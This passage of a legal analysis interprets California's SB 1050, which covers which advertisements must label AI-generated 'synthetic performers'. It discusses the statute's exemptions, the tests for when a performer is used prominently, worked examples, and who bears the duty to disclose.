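The exemption matters mainly when the new voice is not recognizable. If the software makes a well-known actor speak Spanish in what is plainly his own voice, the ad has no synthetic performer to label. A generic Spanish voice could meet the definition by itself, and the company would then need the exemption.

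At first, the only exempt use was translation, which the April amendments added. In their June letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked legislators to add "or other accessibility features", and gave audio descriptions, sign language overlays and better captions as examples. They argued that these uses help people with disabilities and create no risk of material deception. The June amendments did not change the exemption, and TechNet's Robert Boykin repeated the request at the Assembly hearings on 16 and 23 June. The GovBuddy copy of the chaptered text contains the letter's exact wording, so legislators must have accepted it in August.

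Captions don't need an exemption, because they are text and could not be a synthetic performer. An audio description, which tells blind viewers what is on the screen, could easily be one if its voice is synthetic. A generated sign language interpreter fits the definition even better, because it is a lifelike figure giving a visual performance.

The statute does not define "accessibility features". A company could not plausibly call its main AI voice-over an accessibility feature just because blind people can hear it, since the voice is there to sell the product to everyone. Changing an actor's accent within the same language is not translation, and it would be hard to justify as an accessibility feature unless the purpose was to help people who could not otherwise follow the speech.

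The word "solely" is the main limit on the exemption. If an invented saleswoman presents the product and an AI interpreter signs her words, the exemption does not apply, because the company has also used AI to create the saleswoman. Translating her speech into Spanish is not exempt either, because the exemption covers the translation of "a human performer".

A strict reading of "solely" would produce odd results. If a company uses AI to dub a human actor and also to generate a sunset behind him, it has not used AI solely for translation. It would lose the exemption, and a generic dubbed voice might then need a label because of the sunset. A court could avoid this by reading "the use of the generative artificial intelligence" as the use that creates the supposed performer. That reading fits the exemption's purpose, but the text does not clearly require it.

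Dubbing software can also reshape an actor's mouth to match the new words. This is probably still translation, since the mouth changes only to fit the translated speech. Replacing the actor's face with one that might appeal more to Spanish-speaking viewers is not translation. The ad would then show a generated face on a human body, and the company would need to label it if nobody could recognize the performer.

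Changes to the script are harder to judge. Translators routinely replace idioms and shorten sentences, and the exemption would mean little if it allowed only word-for-word versions. But if the Spanish version adds a claim the actor never made in English, such as that the cream works in a week, AI has done more than translate, and the company loses the exemption. Even then, the ad needs a label only if the dubbed voice or altered figure is a synthetic performer. If the actor is recognizable, the ad needs no label, but the company may have materially altered his performance and created a digital replica, which requires his consent.

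## Which advertisements are covered and which are exempt

SB 1050 requires a label on a synthetic performer only when the performer appears in an "advertisement". Section 17610(a)(1) defines an advertisement as an "audio, video, or audiovisual" message or similar communication "disseminated in any manner or by any means, including through online platforms". The message must also be one that its maker intends, or people could reasonably expect, to induce a purchase of goods or services.

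For the disclosure duty in section 17610(b) to apply, the maker must also "cause" the advertisement "to be published in an advertising medium", so a commercial that an agency shows only to its client needs no label. It is less clear how this condition applies to company websites and phone calls.

### How audio left the bill and came back

The February draft covered "any message, statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication, or other representation" that promoted a purchase. That included radio commercials, magazine advertisements and billboards. In April Ashby accepted two amendments, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in its analysis. One inserted the word "audiovisual" after "any", and the other excluded audio-only advertisements. By the Senate floor vote, the bill covered any "video or audiovisual" message, according to the Legislature's floor analysis.

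The 11 June amendments added "audio" to the start of that phrase and removed the exclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not explain why, but it said the amendments brought the bill closer to SB 1146, the bill on health advertisements, which covered audio.

Five days later, Peter Kellison of the California Broadcasters Association told the Assembly's privacy committee that his group was "unclear about the purpose served" and worried about the effect on local broadcasting, according to CalMatters. Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association said a disclosure would be hard to fit into very short audio advertisements. In August, TechNet and its allies asked legislators to restore the exemption, which New York's law has. They argued that in radio, podcast and streaming spots "a spoken disclosure consumes scarce airtime" and that the concern about synthetic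 performers is "at its weakest".

The complaint about airtime has some merit, because radio listeners have to sit through a spoken notice, while television viewers can read one as the commercial continues. One of the law's two model notices, "this performance features a synthetic performer", takes about three seconds to say, which is a tenth of a 30-second advertisement and half of a six-second one. Section 17610 does not exempt short advertisements.

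TechNet's other argument is weaker. A suspicious viewer can look for strange hands or skin, but a listener has only the voice and, as Tim Friedlander told legislators, cannot tell whether it is human. TechNet could plausibly reply that hardly anyone cares who reads out a furniture store's opening hours, but that reply would not be plausible for a voice that claims to have lost 30 pounds on a diet plan.

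Shane Gusman, speaking for SAG-AFTRA at the June hearing, gave the bill's two usual reasons for covering voices: consumers deserve to know "who is pitching them on a product", and the bill was also about the voice performers the union represents. An exemption would also have been odd, since the same AI announcer would have needed a label on television but not on the radio.

The Legislature passed the bill without restoring the exemption for audio-only advertisements, and lawyers agree that the law covers them. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), written the day before the signing, lists audio-only advertisements among the differences from New York's law. Technology Law's summary, updated in October, says the law covers voiceovers.

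### Still images

Suppose a clothing company generates a photorealistic image of a woman wearing its coat and uses it on billboards, in magazines and in banner advertisements. The image falls within the list in section 17610(a)(1), even though it is neither audio nor video, because it is a representation. After the word "message", the list continues with "statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication, or other representation".

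If "audio, video, or audiovisual" limits everything in the list, the law does not cover the coat advertisement. If the phrase limits only the word "message", the picture could count as an "other representation" and might need a label.

Ordinary grammar favors the first reading, in which "audiovisual" applies to every item in the list, just as the beds in "wooden tables, chairs and beds" are wooden too. The objection is that one item would then read "audiovisual audiovisual recording", which nobody would write deliberately. The repetition arose because the February list already included "audiovisual recording", and the April amendment added "audiovisual" in front of the list without deleting the original.

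The amendments also make little sense unless the adjectives limit the whole list. If "audiovisual" had limited only "message", inserting it in April would have achieved almost nothing, because anything it excluded would still have counted as a "statement" or "other representation". The separate sentence excluding audio-only advertisements points the other way, since the bill did not need it if "audiovisual" already excluded radio. But drafters often repeat themselves to be safe. And in June this bill's drafters added "audio" to the front of the list, when deleting the exclusion would have been enough if the adjectives did not limit the whole list.

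The rest of section 17610 mostly supports the narrower reading. Its definition of generative AI lists "text, images, video, and audio" separately, so "video" probably does not include images. Its definition of an advertising medium refers to an entity that makes available "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". A company that owns only printed billboards does not do that, so an advertisement on its billboards would not run in an advertising medium. This definition would not exclude many banner advertisements, because many of the websites that run them also run video.

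The best argument for covering photographs is that the definition of a synthetic performer includes the phrase "visual performance", and a model who poses for a photographer arguably gives one. But silent video also involves a visual performance, so the phrase has a use even if the law excludes photographs. The phrase also seems to come from New York's definition, which Loeb & Loeb's *New York Enacts AI Advertising Disclosure Law Focused on 'Synthetic Performers'* quotes. It describes the performer, and the advertisement must separately meet the definition of an advertisement.

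The governor's press release describes the law as covering "any video or audio advertisement" that uses AI-generated performers to sell something. This shows how the administration understood the bill, but it is poor evidence of what legislators meant. SB 1146 is better evidence. According to a Senate floor analysis from May, that bill applied to the "image, audio, or video" of an AI-generated health professional. The Assembly's privacy committee heard both bills on 16 June, so legislators had a model for covering images and did not use it in SB 1050.

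Still images are probably outside the law, though an advertiser cannot be certain until a court decides. A violation of SB 1050 is also a violation of section 17500, which is a crime, and courts hesitate to extend a criminal law beyond its words. The law's purpose does favor covering photographs, because a shopper can mistake a generated person for a real one as easily in a photograph as in a video. Gusman's acne cream example involved "before and after images", which would work just as well in a magazine.

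Law firms have given little guidance on still images. Technology Law's updated summary does not mention them, and neither do Tobey and colleagues. Before the bill was signed, Jablon and Malouf advised companies to build a searchable inventory of "digital assets that may require disclosure", but did not distinguish photographs from video.

An advertiser who relies on this reading has to keep the picture still and silent. If the clothing company adds a voice-over to the photograph, or uses it in a slideshow with music, the ad becomes audiovisual.

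Unlike a photograph, a silent video loop counts as an advertisement under SB 1050. An example is a loop in which the company animates the woman so that she turns and smiles on an electronic street screen. It counts even without sound, because the word "video" would add nothing to "audiovisual" if a video had to include sound.

The owner of the screen could still argue that it is not an advertising medium, because the definition of that term mentions only "audio or audiovisual" advertisements. This looks like an oversight. The drafters added "video" to the definition of an advertisement in the spring, but the final definition of an advertising medium lacks the word. A court could treat silent video as audiovisual, as federal copyright law does by defining audiovisual works as related images with "accompanying sounds, if any".

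### What counts as selling

Section 17610 covers messages that promote "the purchase of goods or services, as described in Section 17500". Section 17500 bans misleading statements by anyone who acts "with intent directly or indirectly to dispose of real or personal property" or "to perform services, professional or otherwise, or anything of any nature whatsoever".

The reference to section 17500 helps to settle two kinds of case. The first is an advertisement that sells indirectly. A car company might run a film that shows a computer-generated family on a road trip but never mentions a model or a price. The film is still meant to sell cars eventually, and section 17500 includes people who sell "indirectly".

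SB 1050 probably covers an advertisement in which an AI-generated host gives a video tour of a house. Lawyers do not normally call a house "goods", but section 17500 expressly includes real property, and the tour likely also promotes the agent's services.

Unlike section 17500, section 17610 also covers messages that people could reasonably expect to induce a purchase. A company cannot avoid the disclosure requirement by calling its video educational if an AI nutritionist spends two minutes explaining why people need a vitamin the company sells.

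SB 1050 does not cover **political advertisements** because they promote a vote, not a purchase. An AI-generated "worried mother" in a campaign commercial needs no label, even though voters may take her for a real constituent. If the campaign uses the same figure to sell T-shirts, the commercial promotes a purchase of goods and is not excluded on this ground. Other California laws regulate AI in election material.

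**Charity appeals** are exempt in effect because donors do not buy anything, although section 17610 does not mention charities. A food bank could use a synthetic volunteer to ask for donations without disclosing it. An advertisement for the food bank's charity auction or secondhand shop would be covered, because the food bank is selling something.

**Recruitment advertisements** offer people work rather than something to buy, so a hospital can use an unlabeled synthetic nurse to attract applicants. A restaurant chain would have a weaker case for omitting the label if its synthetic cook spent most of a recruitment video praising the burgers, since people could reasonably expect the video to bring in customers. An advertisement for a paid training course promotes a purchase, even if the advertiser presents the course as a job opportunity.

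**A paid influencer post** can easily be an advertisement, even if it looks like an ordinary post. If a cosmetics company pays the operators of an AI-generated influencer to post a video in which she recommends its lipstick, the video is meant to sell lipstick, and the social network that carries it is an advertising medium. A single photograph of her holding the lipstick is a still image and probably needs no label. Influencers often post both, so one campaign could need labels on some posts but not others. Jablon and Malouf recommend that companies update their influencer agreements to cover synthetic content.

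It is harder to tell whether the law covers an unpaid post. Suppose a fan of the lipstick makes a video in which a generated woman praises it, and the fan earns nothing. A court would probably conclude that the fan is not an advertiser, because section 17500 concerns people who are trying to sell something and the findings describe the label as a "commercial disclosure". However, the words "reasonably expected to induce" could cover the video if read alone. The answer would likely change if the fan earned a commission on each sale.

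### Websites, live sales and phone calls

**A brand's video on its own website** meets the definition of an advertisement, but it is covered only if the company also publishes it in an advertising medium. That term covers broadcasters, platforms and similar businesses, and any "other person or entity" that makes an audio or audiovisual advertisement available to Californians. Read literally, this includes a company that puts a commercial on its own site, because the company makes the commercial available and can remove it.

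The company could reply that the listed businesses mostly carry other people's advertisements. It could also point to the rule that a medium must stop accepting payment for an advertisement after receiving a court order, which makes no sense for a company that pays nobody. Both arguments are reasonable, but the literal reading is somewhat stronger, because otherwise a skincare company would have to label a video on a social network but not the same video on its home page. This dispute matters less if the home page plays the video through an outside service such as YouTube, which is plainly an online platform.

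The definition also covers **AI hosts who sell live**. Some online stores stream video of a host demonstrating products and taking orders, and generative AI can produce that host in real time. The definition does not require a recording. It covers a "message" and a "digital communication", and a live stream is both. The company creates the performance at the same time as the platform publishes it.

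A customer's private conversation with a lifelike AI sales assistant on a store's website is harder to classify. It is meant to sell, but it is closer to talking to a shop assistant than to watching a commercial. A different law, AB 1609, may require a notice. It was signed by the governor this year and requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose when a customer is dealing with a chatbot, according to Technology Law.

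**A sales phone call with an AI voice** is an audio message meant to induce a purchase, and the channel can be "any means". The obstacle to coverage is again the requirement of publication in an advertising medium. The phone company transmits the call but normally cannot remove one sales pitch from its network. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the exclusion for businesses that cannot take an advertisement down would protect those "merely acting as conduits".

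SB 1050 probably does not cover an individual call, because people do not usually say that a caller has "published" a one-to-one conversation. A prosecutor could argue that the caller is its own medium, as a company with a website may be. That argument is stronger when a company plays the same recorded pitch to 50,000 people, and whether SB 1050 covers those calls is unclear. A separate 2024 California law, AB 2905, requires callers who use automatic dialing to play recorded messages to disclose an AI-generated voice.

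### Advertisements made outside California

Section 17610(b) imposes the duty on "any person", without specifying the person's location. The February draft referred to "the creation or dissemination of an advertisement in this state". The final text omits those words and places the connection to California in the definition of an advertising medium, which must make advertisements available "to consumers in this state".

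A furniture company in Texas that hires a London agency to make a commercial must therefore label it if the commercial runs on a streaming service in California. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* also describes the law as applying to advertisements "shown in California". A company that runs one commercial nationwide will have to label it everywhere or make a separate version for California.

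Read literally, the text can cover an advertisement that no Californian sees, as long as the medium serves Californians. Suppose a car dealer in Maine buys YouTube advertisements that only people in Maine can see. YouTube makes other advertisements available in California, so the dealer has published in an advertising medium. A court would almost certainly not require a label here, because California courts presume that a state law does not apply outside the state unless legislators clearly intended it to. The order to take down an unlawful advertisement also applies only "in this state".

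If a Los Angeles studio makes an advertisement that runs only on a Japanese television station with no Californian audience, the law does not apply, because the station is not an advertising medium under SB 1050. The studio faces more legal risk if the advertisement runs on a national platform but only in Texas. Section 17500 covers misleading statements spread "from this state before the public in any state", and a prosecutor could argue that SB 1050 should reach as far. The better view is that it does not, because its definitions refer to consumers in California.

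### Films, games and other expressive works

Section 17610(d)(4) exempts advertisements for expressive works, which include films, television programs, streaming content, documentaries, video games and "other similar audio or audiovisual works". The exemption has been in the bill since February, but it mentioned only "similar audiovisual works" until the June version added "audio". The final text therefore probably covers advertisements for podcasts, music albums and audiobooks too.

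The exemption's only condition is that the use of a synthetic performer in the advertisement must be "consistent with its use in the expressive work". A studio can therefore show synthetic performers from a film or game in its advertisements without disclosing them, but the exemption doesn't cover a synthetic performer created just to sell the film or game.

Suppose a company uses generative AI to create a lifelike face and voice for Mara, a cargo ship captain in its video game. A trailer that shows Mara speaking lines from the game needs no label, because she appears in the trailer as she does in the game.

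The company then makes a second trailer, in which a generated young man sits on a sofa, says he has played the game for 60 hours and urges viewers to buy it. He does not appear in the game, and his role as a satisfied customer is unrelated to how the game uses any performer. The second trailer therefore does not meet the condition and needs a label.

A game trailer with an AI-generated narrator falls between these examples if the narrator's voice is not in the game. The word "its" in "its use in the expressive work" most naturally refers to the synthetic performer in the advertisement, so the same performer should appear in the work. The company might argue that the game has many other AI voices and that its use of AI is therefore consistent overall. But on that reading, one generated sailor in the background of the game would be enough to exempt the advertisement with the young man on the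 sofa.

"Consistent" does not mean identical, however. Trailers often shorten scenes, reorder them or include shots that the finished work leaves out, but this should not matter if the performer plays the same part. The case is less clear if Mara turns to the camera and tells viewers to order the game by Friday, because she is the same character, but in the game she commands a ship and does not sell anything. A cautious company would label that version.

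The exemption applies only to an advertisement for the work itself. A fast-food commercial that features Mara advertises food, even if the restaurant gives away a toy ship to promote the game. Advertisements for a streaming service are less clear. A trailer for one of its series promotes "streaming content", but a commercial in which a synthetic family praises the low monthly price promotes a subscription. Because the family also does not appear in any program, that commercial should need a label.

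Printed books fit the exemption for expressive works poorly. A novel is an expressive work, but the exemption's list ends with "similar audio or audiovisual works", and a printed page cannot contain a synthetic performer. A video advertisement in which an AI-generated woman plays the novel's heroine would therefore probably need a label. But if an audiobook has an AI narrator, the publisher can play a sample of the narration in an advertisement without a label.

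### Health advertisements and SB 1146

SB 1050 has no special rule for health advertisements, although the earlier June version did. That version included a clause to avoid overlap with SB 1146, Senator Lena Gonzalez's bill on AI-generated health care providers. If both bills became law, the clause would have exempted the makers of advertisements in which a synthetic performer appeared as a health care provider to sell a health product.

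The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1146. Gonzalez argued that scammers were using AI-generated doctors to sell unproven supplements, and cited an investigation that found more than 100 such videos on social media in one month. According to LegiScan, the Senate passed the bill 36 to 0 in May, and two Assembly committees approved it in June. The Assembly Appropriations Committee then held it on 13 August, and LegiScan lists no reason. An earlier Senate fiscal estimate found that the bill could cost the courts hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

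The final text of SB 1050 does not contain the clause about SB 1146, so the general rule covers an invented doctor who recommends a supplement in a video, just as it covers an invented teenager who recommends acne cream.

SB 1050's general rule is weaker than SB 1146 in several ways. SB 1146 would have required advertisers to state that "no human healthcare provider is depicted", while SB 1050 accepts a notice that the performance features a synthetic performer. That notice discloses that the doctor is artificial, but it does not directly address the medical authority that makes the doctor persuasive. Unlike SB 1050, SB 1146 also covered AI copies of real doctors, except when the doctor had consented and agreed with the statements.

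SB 1146 and SB 1050 differ most on still pictures. If a supplement company puts a generated photograph of a man in a white coat in a banner advertisement, SB 1146 would have required a disclosure, but SB 1050 probably does not. A prosecutor would have to use ordinary false advertising law and show that the picture misleads people, for example by suggesting that a doctor has endorsed the supplement when none has.

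## When a synthetic performer is used "prominently"

A synthetic performer in an advertisement that SB 1050 covers needs a label only if the advertisement "prominently includes" the performer. Section 17610(a)(5) contains three tests for this, and a performer who meets any one of them is prominent:

- **Foreground test, paragraph (A):** the performer is "in the foreground and demonstrating or illustrating the product or service".
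- **Narration test, paragraph (B):** the performer is "providing or voicing the on- or off-camera narration or commercial message".
- **Reaction test, paragraph (C):** the performer is "illustrating or reacting to" that narration or message.

The statutory definition of "prominently" replaces the everyday sense of standing out. It sets no minimum size or screen time, and it does not compare the performer with anyone else in the shot. An AI-generated man could fill half the screen, reading a newspaper on a bench while the advertised car drives past behind him, and still fail the foreground test because he is not showing viewers anything about the car. An AI voice can meet the narration test in one sentence, even though viewers never see a performer.

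Only paragraph (A) requires the performer to be in the foreground, so a background figure who reacts to the sales pitch can need a label under paragraph (C). Jablon and Malouf, writing two days after the bill passed, described the foreground and narration tests accurately but did not mention paragraph (C)'s reaction test. GovBuddy's own summary, printed above the chaptered text, does not mention prominence.

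### How the word entered the bill

The early versions had no prominence requirement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the February draft and the California Legislature's floor analysis of the April text both describe a disclosure duty that applied to any synthetic performer in an advertisement. The sentence creating that duty still did not contain "prominently" when TechNet proposed changes to it in a letter of 8 June.

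The evidence from June conflicts on whether the bill included the word "prominently". On 16 June, five days after legislators amended the bill, TechNet's Robert Boykin complained to the Assembly's privacy committee about "the recent removal" of the word. The next witness, Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association, asked the committee to clarify "the new amendment limiting disclosure" to performers who appear prominently, according to CalMatters. Both witnesses repeated their statements to the arts committee a week later.

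They could not both have been right about the published bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the 11 June text lists the bill's definitions and restates the duty without mentioning prominence. This supports Boykin's view that the word was missing, but not his claim that legislators had removed it, since no earlier version seems to have included it. Most likely, lobbyists had seen a draft of the June amendments that contained the word, and it was removed before the amendments became public. It would then have entered the bill in August.

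The June text may also have included the word without defining it, and the committee's analysis may have left it out. One later hearing fits this explanation better. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), a transcript from 30 June, shows that Patack asked for clarification again and Boykin no longer said the word had been removed.

The three-part definition must have come from one or both of the August rounds of amendments. On 23 June, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur said that prominence should be "a little more defined". The arts committee's chair, Chris Ward, agreed and thought the Judiciary Committee was the best place to do it, according to CalMatters. But LegiScan's history shows that the Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 30 June without amending it, and TechNet's August floor alert quotes from the definition.

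Legislators had little opportunity to explain the tests in public, so anyone interpreting them has to rely mainly on the wording. CalMatters lists no recorded discussion of the bill between the 30 June hearing and the final votes on 31 August, when the Assembly spent about one minute on it and the Senate about two.

### The foreground test

A performer must meet both parts of this test, by being in the foreground and by demonstrating or illustrating what the advertisement sells.

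Section 17610 does not define "foreground". The word can mean the part of a picture nearest the camera or the part that gets the viewer's attention, and these are usually the same. They differ when an ad shows an AI-generated presenter over the blurred shoulder of a human customer. The shoulder is nearer, but viewers look at the presenter. A court would probably treat her as in the foreground, since otherwise an advertiser could avoid the test by placing an object in front of her.

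"Demonstrating" a product means showing how it works or what it does. "Illustrating" is broader. An AI-generated patient lying in a dentist's chair illustrates the service without demonstrating it. A woman with clear skin beside a jar of cream illustrates the result the company promises.

If the AI-generated hand in TechNet's June letter counts as a synthetic performer, it would easily meet this test. A close-up of the hand holding the product puts the hand in the foreground, and modeling a product is a way of demonstrating it.

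### The narration test

The narration test covers voice-overs as well as presenters who speak on camera. The voice does not have to make any claim about the product, so an AI announcer who reads a furniture store's opening hours meets the test.

Most radio and podcast advertisements will need a label under this test or not at all, because sound has no foreground. Advertisers would have only a weak argument that radio narration is neither "on-" nor "off-camera" because radio has no camera. A radio announcer is off camera in the ordinary sense. Legislators also deliberately added audio advertisements to the bill, and most of these would escape the duty to disclose if the argument succeeded.

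The statute is less clear about whether an ad needs a label when an AI voice provides only part of the narration. Suppose a human actor narrates a car commercial and an AI voice adds "terms and conditions apply" at the end. The statute refers to "the" narration, which could mean all of it. But an advertiser could then avoid the label by paying a human to read one line, so a court would more likely decide that any part is enough. The car company could still argue that the legal notice is separate from both the narration and the sales message.

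Another difficulty is that section 17610 does not define "commercial message". The phrase could mean the sales pitch or the entire commercial, as it does when a television host promises to return "after these messages". The difference matters for any performer who speaks without selling. For example, a coffee commercial might open with an AI-generated neighbor saying "Lovely morning" over a garden fence. He is not narrating, but if the whole commercial is the message, he is voicing part of it.

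The narrow reading is better, although the broad one has some support because the definition of "advertisement" describes it as a kind of "message". Everywhere else, the drafters used "advertisement" when they meant the whole ad. On the broad reading, almost anyone who appeared in a commercial would also help to illustrate its message, so the word "prominently" would exclude hardly anybody. On the narrow reading, the message is the sales pitch, and the neighbor needs a label only if he recommends the coffee.

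### The reaction test

A performer "reacts" to narration or a sales pitch by responding to it. For example, an AI-generated shopper at the back of a store might gasp when a human presenter announces the price of a television. She meets the test if viewers can see her respond, even if she is small, silent and out of focus.

The test can also apply to sound. If a comedian jokes about a rival's mattress in a radio commercial and the producer adds AI-generated laughter, the laughter is a reaction to the pitch. However, an advertiser could argue that a laugh track is a sound effect, not the performance of a human performer.

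"Illustrating" the narration means acting out or depicting what the narrator describes. For example, an AI-generated man might lie staring at the ceiling while a narrator says that back pain keeps millions of people awake. He illustrates the narration but does not demonstrate the advertised mattress, because he never touches it.

In its August alert to Assembly members, TechNet called the definition "overbroad" because it applied to any appearance that illustrates or reacts to a commercial message. TechNet said the definition provided "no meaningful clarity" and was "contrary to an ordinary understanding" of "prominently".

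Legislators may give a word a special meaning, and they did so with "prominently". TechNet was right that this departs from ordinary usage, since few people would call a gasping shopper at the back of a store prominent. The complaint about clarity is stronger for "illustrating" than for "reacting". It is usually easy to see whether a figure reacts to a pitch, but advertisers choose nearly everything in a commercial to support its message, so in a loose sense every figure illustrates it.

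An advertiser has two good arguments against that loose sense. First, courts sometimes consider the ordinary meaning of a word when its definition is unclear, and "prominently" suggests that some performers must fall outside the definition. Second, courts try not to interpret one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. If any figure who supports the message met the reaction test, the foreground test would add almost nothing, because a performer who illustrates a product nearly always supports the message about it.

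These arguments do not justify adding a foreground requirement to paragraph (C). Legislators included those words in paragraph (A) and left them out two lines later, and courts normally treat such an omission as deliberate. A better solution is to require a specific link between what the figure does and what the narrator or pitch conveys. Paragraph (A) would then concern figures who show the product, and paragraph (C) would concern figures who act out or respond to what the advertisement says about it. The sleepless man would need a label, but an AI-generated jogger who only makes a street look lively would not.

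TechNet had asked for illustrative uses to be exempt, but the final text instead lists "illustrating" among the things that make a performer prominent. This drafting history would make it hard for an advertiser to persuade a court that a performer needs no disclosure because its use is only illustrative.

### Worked cases

The cases below assume that the advertisement is otherwise covered and that the figure or voice is realistic enough to count as a synthetic performer.

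| Use of the performer | Label needed? | Clear or arguable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI presenter holds a blender and switches it on | Yes | Clear | She is in the foreground and demonstrating the product |
| An AI voice narrates footage of real people | Yes | Clear | The voice provides off-camera narration |
| Blurred AI passers-by walk behind a human actor | No | Clear | They are in the background and do not speak, act out the pitch or react to it |
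| An AI crowd cheers after a human actor shouts a slogan | Yes | Clear | The crowd reacts to the commercial message |
| An AI family smiles beside a car | Probably | Arguable | The family may illustrate the car or the narrator's words |
| An AI face appears for two seconds in a montage | Depends on the narration | Arguable | No minimum time applies, but the face must still meet one of the tests |
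| An AI couple walks on a beach in a drug commercial | Probably | Arguable | The couple may illustrate the promised benefit |

The presenter in the blender ad does not have to speak to be used prominently. If she recommends the blender aloud, she also meets the narration test. If she only holds it up for the camera without switching it on, she is still used prominently because she is showing viewers the product.

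For the voice-over, the real people on screen don't affect the answer, even if they are the only people viewers notice. The answer would change only if the real people spoke the whole pitch themselves and the AI voice had some other role, such as a phone's voice announcing a missed call in the background.

**The passers-by**, like the blurry figures in TechNet's letter, need no label as long as they only walk past. But if the commercial sells jackets, the narrator says "Get noticed", and the passers-by turn to stare at the human actor, they are acting out the narrator's words and probably meet the reaction test, even though they are blurry.

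The family is harder to classify. If the camera frames them with the car, they are in the foreground, but they don't demonstrate the car by standing beside it. The manufacturer could say that they illustrate a typical customer, not the product, and that the same shot would work as well for life insurance. A prosecutor could reply that the company put them there to show who the car is for.

The narration may settle whether the family is used prominently. If the narrator says that the car has room for everyone you love, the family illustrates those words and meets the reaction test, whether or not they are in the foreground. Many car commercials include a similar line, so a cautious manufacturer would add the label. If the family climbs in and folds down the back seats, they are demonstrating the car, so their use is clearly prominent.

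Because there is no minimum time, even a brief appearance by a synthetic performer can require a label. Suppose a bank's commercial shows 12 faces for two seconds each, and one is AI-generated. If the narrator says the bank serves people from every part of California, the AI-generated face depicts one of those people and probably needs a label. If the faces appear between shots of bridges and beaches, with only music and a logo at the end, the link to any message is much weaker, and the bank has a good argument for omitting the label. If the AI-generated face says "I switched, and I'm glad I did", it delivers part of the pitch, and two seconds is enough to meet the narration test.

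A familiar kind of drug commercial shows a cheerful couple walking a dog on the beach while a narrator lists side effects. The couple's actions don't illustrate the side effects. But if the narrator has just said that the drug helps patients get back to the things they enjoy, the couple is acting out that promise. The company could argue that the footage only sets a mood, but that argument gets harder to make the more closely the pictures match the words.

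### The stadium crowd

The Motion Picture Association raised the example of a stadium full of AI-generated people at all three Assembly committee hearings in June. Patack asked whether the crowd would be prominent because of its size or because it took up much of the screen, and whether the advertisement would fall outside the law if human actors stood in the foreground and were its main focus.

On 23 June, Zbur gave the example of Jennifer Lopez performing to a stadium of "reproduced people". A colleague, Sharon Quirk-Silva, joked that Lopez would "take up all the space", so nobody would have to wonder about the people behind her. Her remark fits the ordinary meaning of prominence, which depends on who else is in the picture. A week later Zbur supported the bill again but asked Ashby to tighten this part of it. He argued that filmmakers should be able to put an artificial crowd behind a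 human actor because filling a stadium with real people would involve "enormous expense".

The final definition resolves part of Patack's question. The crowd's size and share of the screen do not matter, because none of the tests mentions them. The word "foreground" in paragraph (A) may be a response to her question, which also used it. If human actors stand in front, the AI crowd behind them does not meet the foreground test, even if every spectator is wearing the advertised jersey.

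The human actors do not exempt the advertisement, because the AI crowd can still meet another test. Suppose Lopez appears in a perfume commercial. If the crowd cheers her singing, it is reacting to the concert rather than a sales pitch, and the company has a strong case for omitting the label. If the crowd roars when she holds up the bottle and says its name, it is reacting to the commercial message. If it chants the name in AI-generated voices, it is also voicing that message. Her fame and her place at the front of the shot do not change the result.

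What the company is selling can also matter. Suppose a football team advertises season tickets with an AI crowd cheering a touchdown, while a narrator says that nothing compares with the roar of the stadium. The spectators probably need a label because they illustrate what the narrator describes, even if they ignore the narrator. The same scene in a tire commercial probably would not need one.

SB 1050 therefore only partly resolves Zbur's concern about cost. Advertisers can use AI crowds as background without a label, but they need one if the crowd serves as an audience for the pitch. Editing alone can create that need. If an editor inserts the company's slogan just before an AI crowd cheers a touchdown, viewers will see the crowd cheering the slogan, and the advertisement will probably need a label.

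## Who must disclose, in what words, and what a violation can cost

Section 17610(b) applies to any person who "create[s] and cause[s] to be published" an advertisement that lacks a required label. Someone who does only one of these things has no duty to disclose. The Legislature's May floor analysis paraphrased the rule as "create or publish", which makes it look much broader than it is.

### Brands, agencies, freelancers and influencers

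Suppose a skincare brand hires an agency, the agency generates a video of an invented woman, and the brand buys the airtime. Under a strict reading, the law would cover neither company, because neither one both created the advertisement and had it published. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt commercials from the many large advertisers that work this way.

The most likely solution is to treat the brand as a creator because it ordered, paid for and approved the video. This fits the Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, California courts hold a company liable for practices it took part in or controlled, but not merely because a contractor broke the law.

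The agency is also bound if it places the advertisement with television stations or platforms. If it only delivers the finished file, it can argue that the brand alone caused the publication. New York's law has no such gap because it covers anyone who "produces or creates" an advertisement. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reads that phrase as presumably including both the advertiser and the agency.

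A freelancer who generates the synthetic woman for a flat fee and emails the video to the agency doesn't control whether it runs, so the freelancer probably doesn't have to label it. That changes if the brand also pays the freelancer to upload the video to the brand's accounts.

An influencer who both makes and posts a sponsored video with an AI-generated presenter must label it. If the influencer only reposts the brand's finished video, the duty stays with the brand. It is less clear whether a brand is liable when it pays for a post but leaves the content to the influencer. The more the brand controls the script and the final cut, the more easily a prosecutor could argue that it is a creator.

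Jablon and Malouf advise companies to add representations, warranties and indemnities on synthetic content to their contracts with vendors and influencers. For example, an agency might promise that its video contains no undisclosed synthetic performer and agree to cover the brand's losses if it does. These terms can determine who pays for a violation, but they do not change who must disclose.

### Advertisements made before 2027

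SB 1050 has no transition rule, so it is unclear whether a company must label an advertisement that it made in October 2026 and still runs in January 2027. The company could argue that new laws do not normally apply to past conduct. But nobody violates section 17610(b) until an unlabeled advertisement is published, and publication that January is not past conduct.

If the company books new airtime for the old advertisement in February, it should add a label. It should probably also label a campaign it booked in 2026 but can still edit or stop. The company has a better argument for not labeling a video it uploaded to YouTube in 2025 and has not touched since, because it has taken no new step to publish the video since the law took effect.

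### Whether the advertiser has to know

Section 17610(b) contains no knowledge requirement. Under a literal reading, a brand violates the law if it runs an unlabeled commercial with a generated actress, even if the agency that made the commercial claimed to have filmed a real one.

Section 17500 covers only statements that the advertiser knows, or "by the exercise of reasonable care" should know, to be untrue or misleading, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*. SB 1050 provides that a missing label "constitutes" a violation of that section, but it does not settle whether the knowledge standard applies to missing labels.

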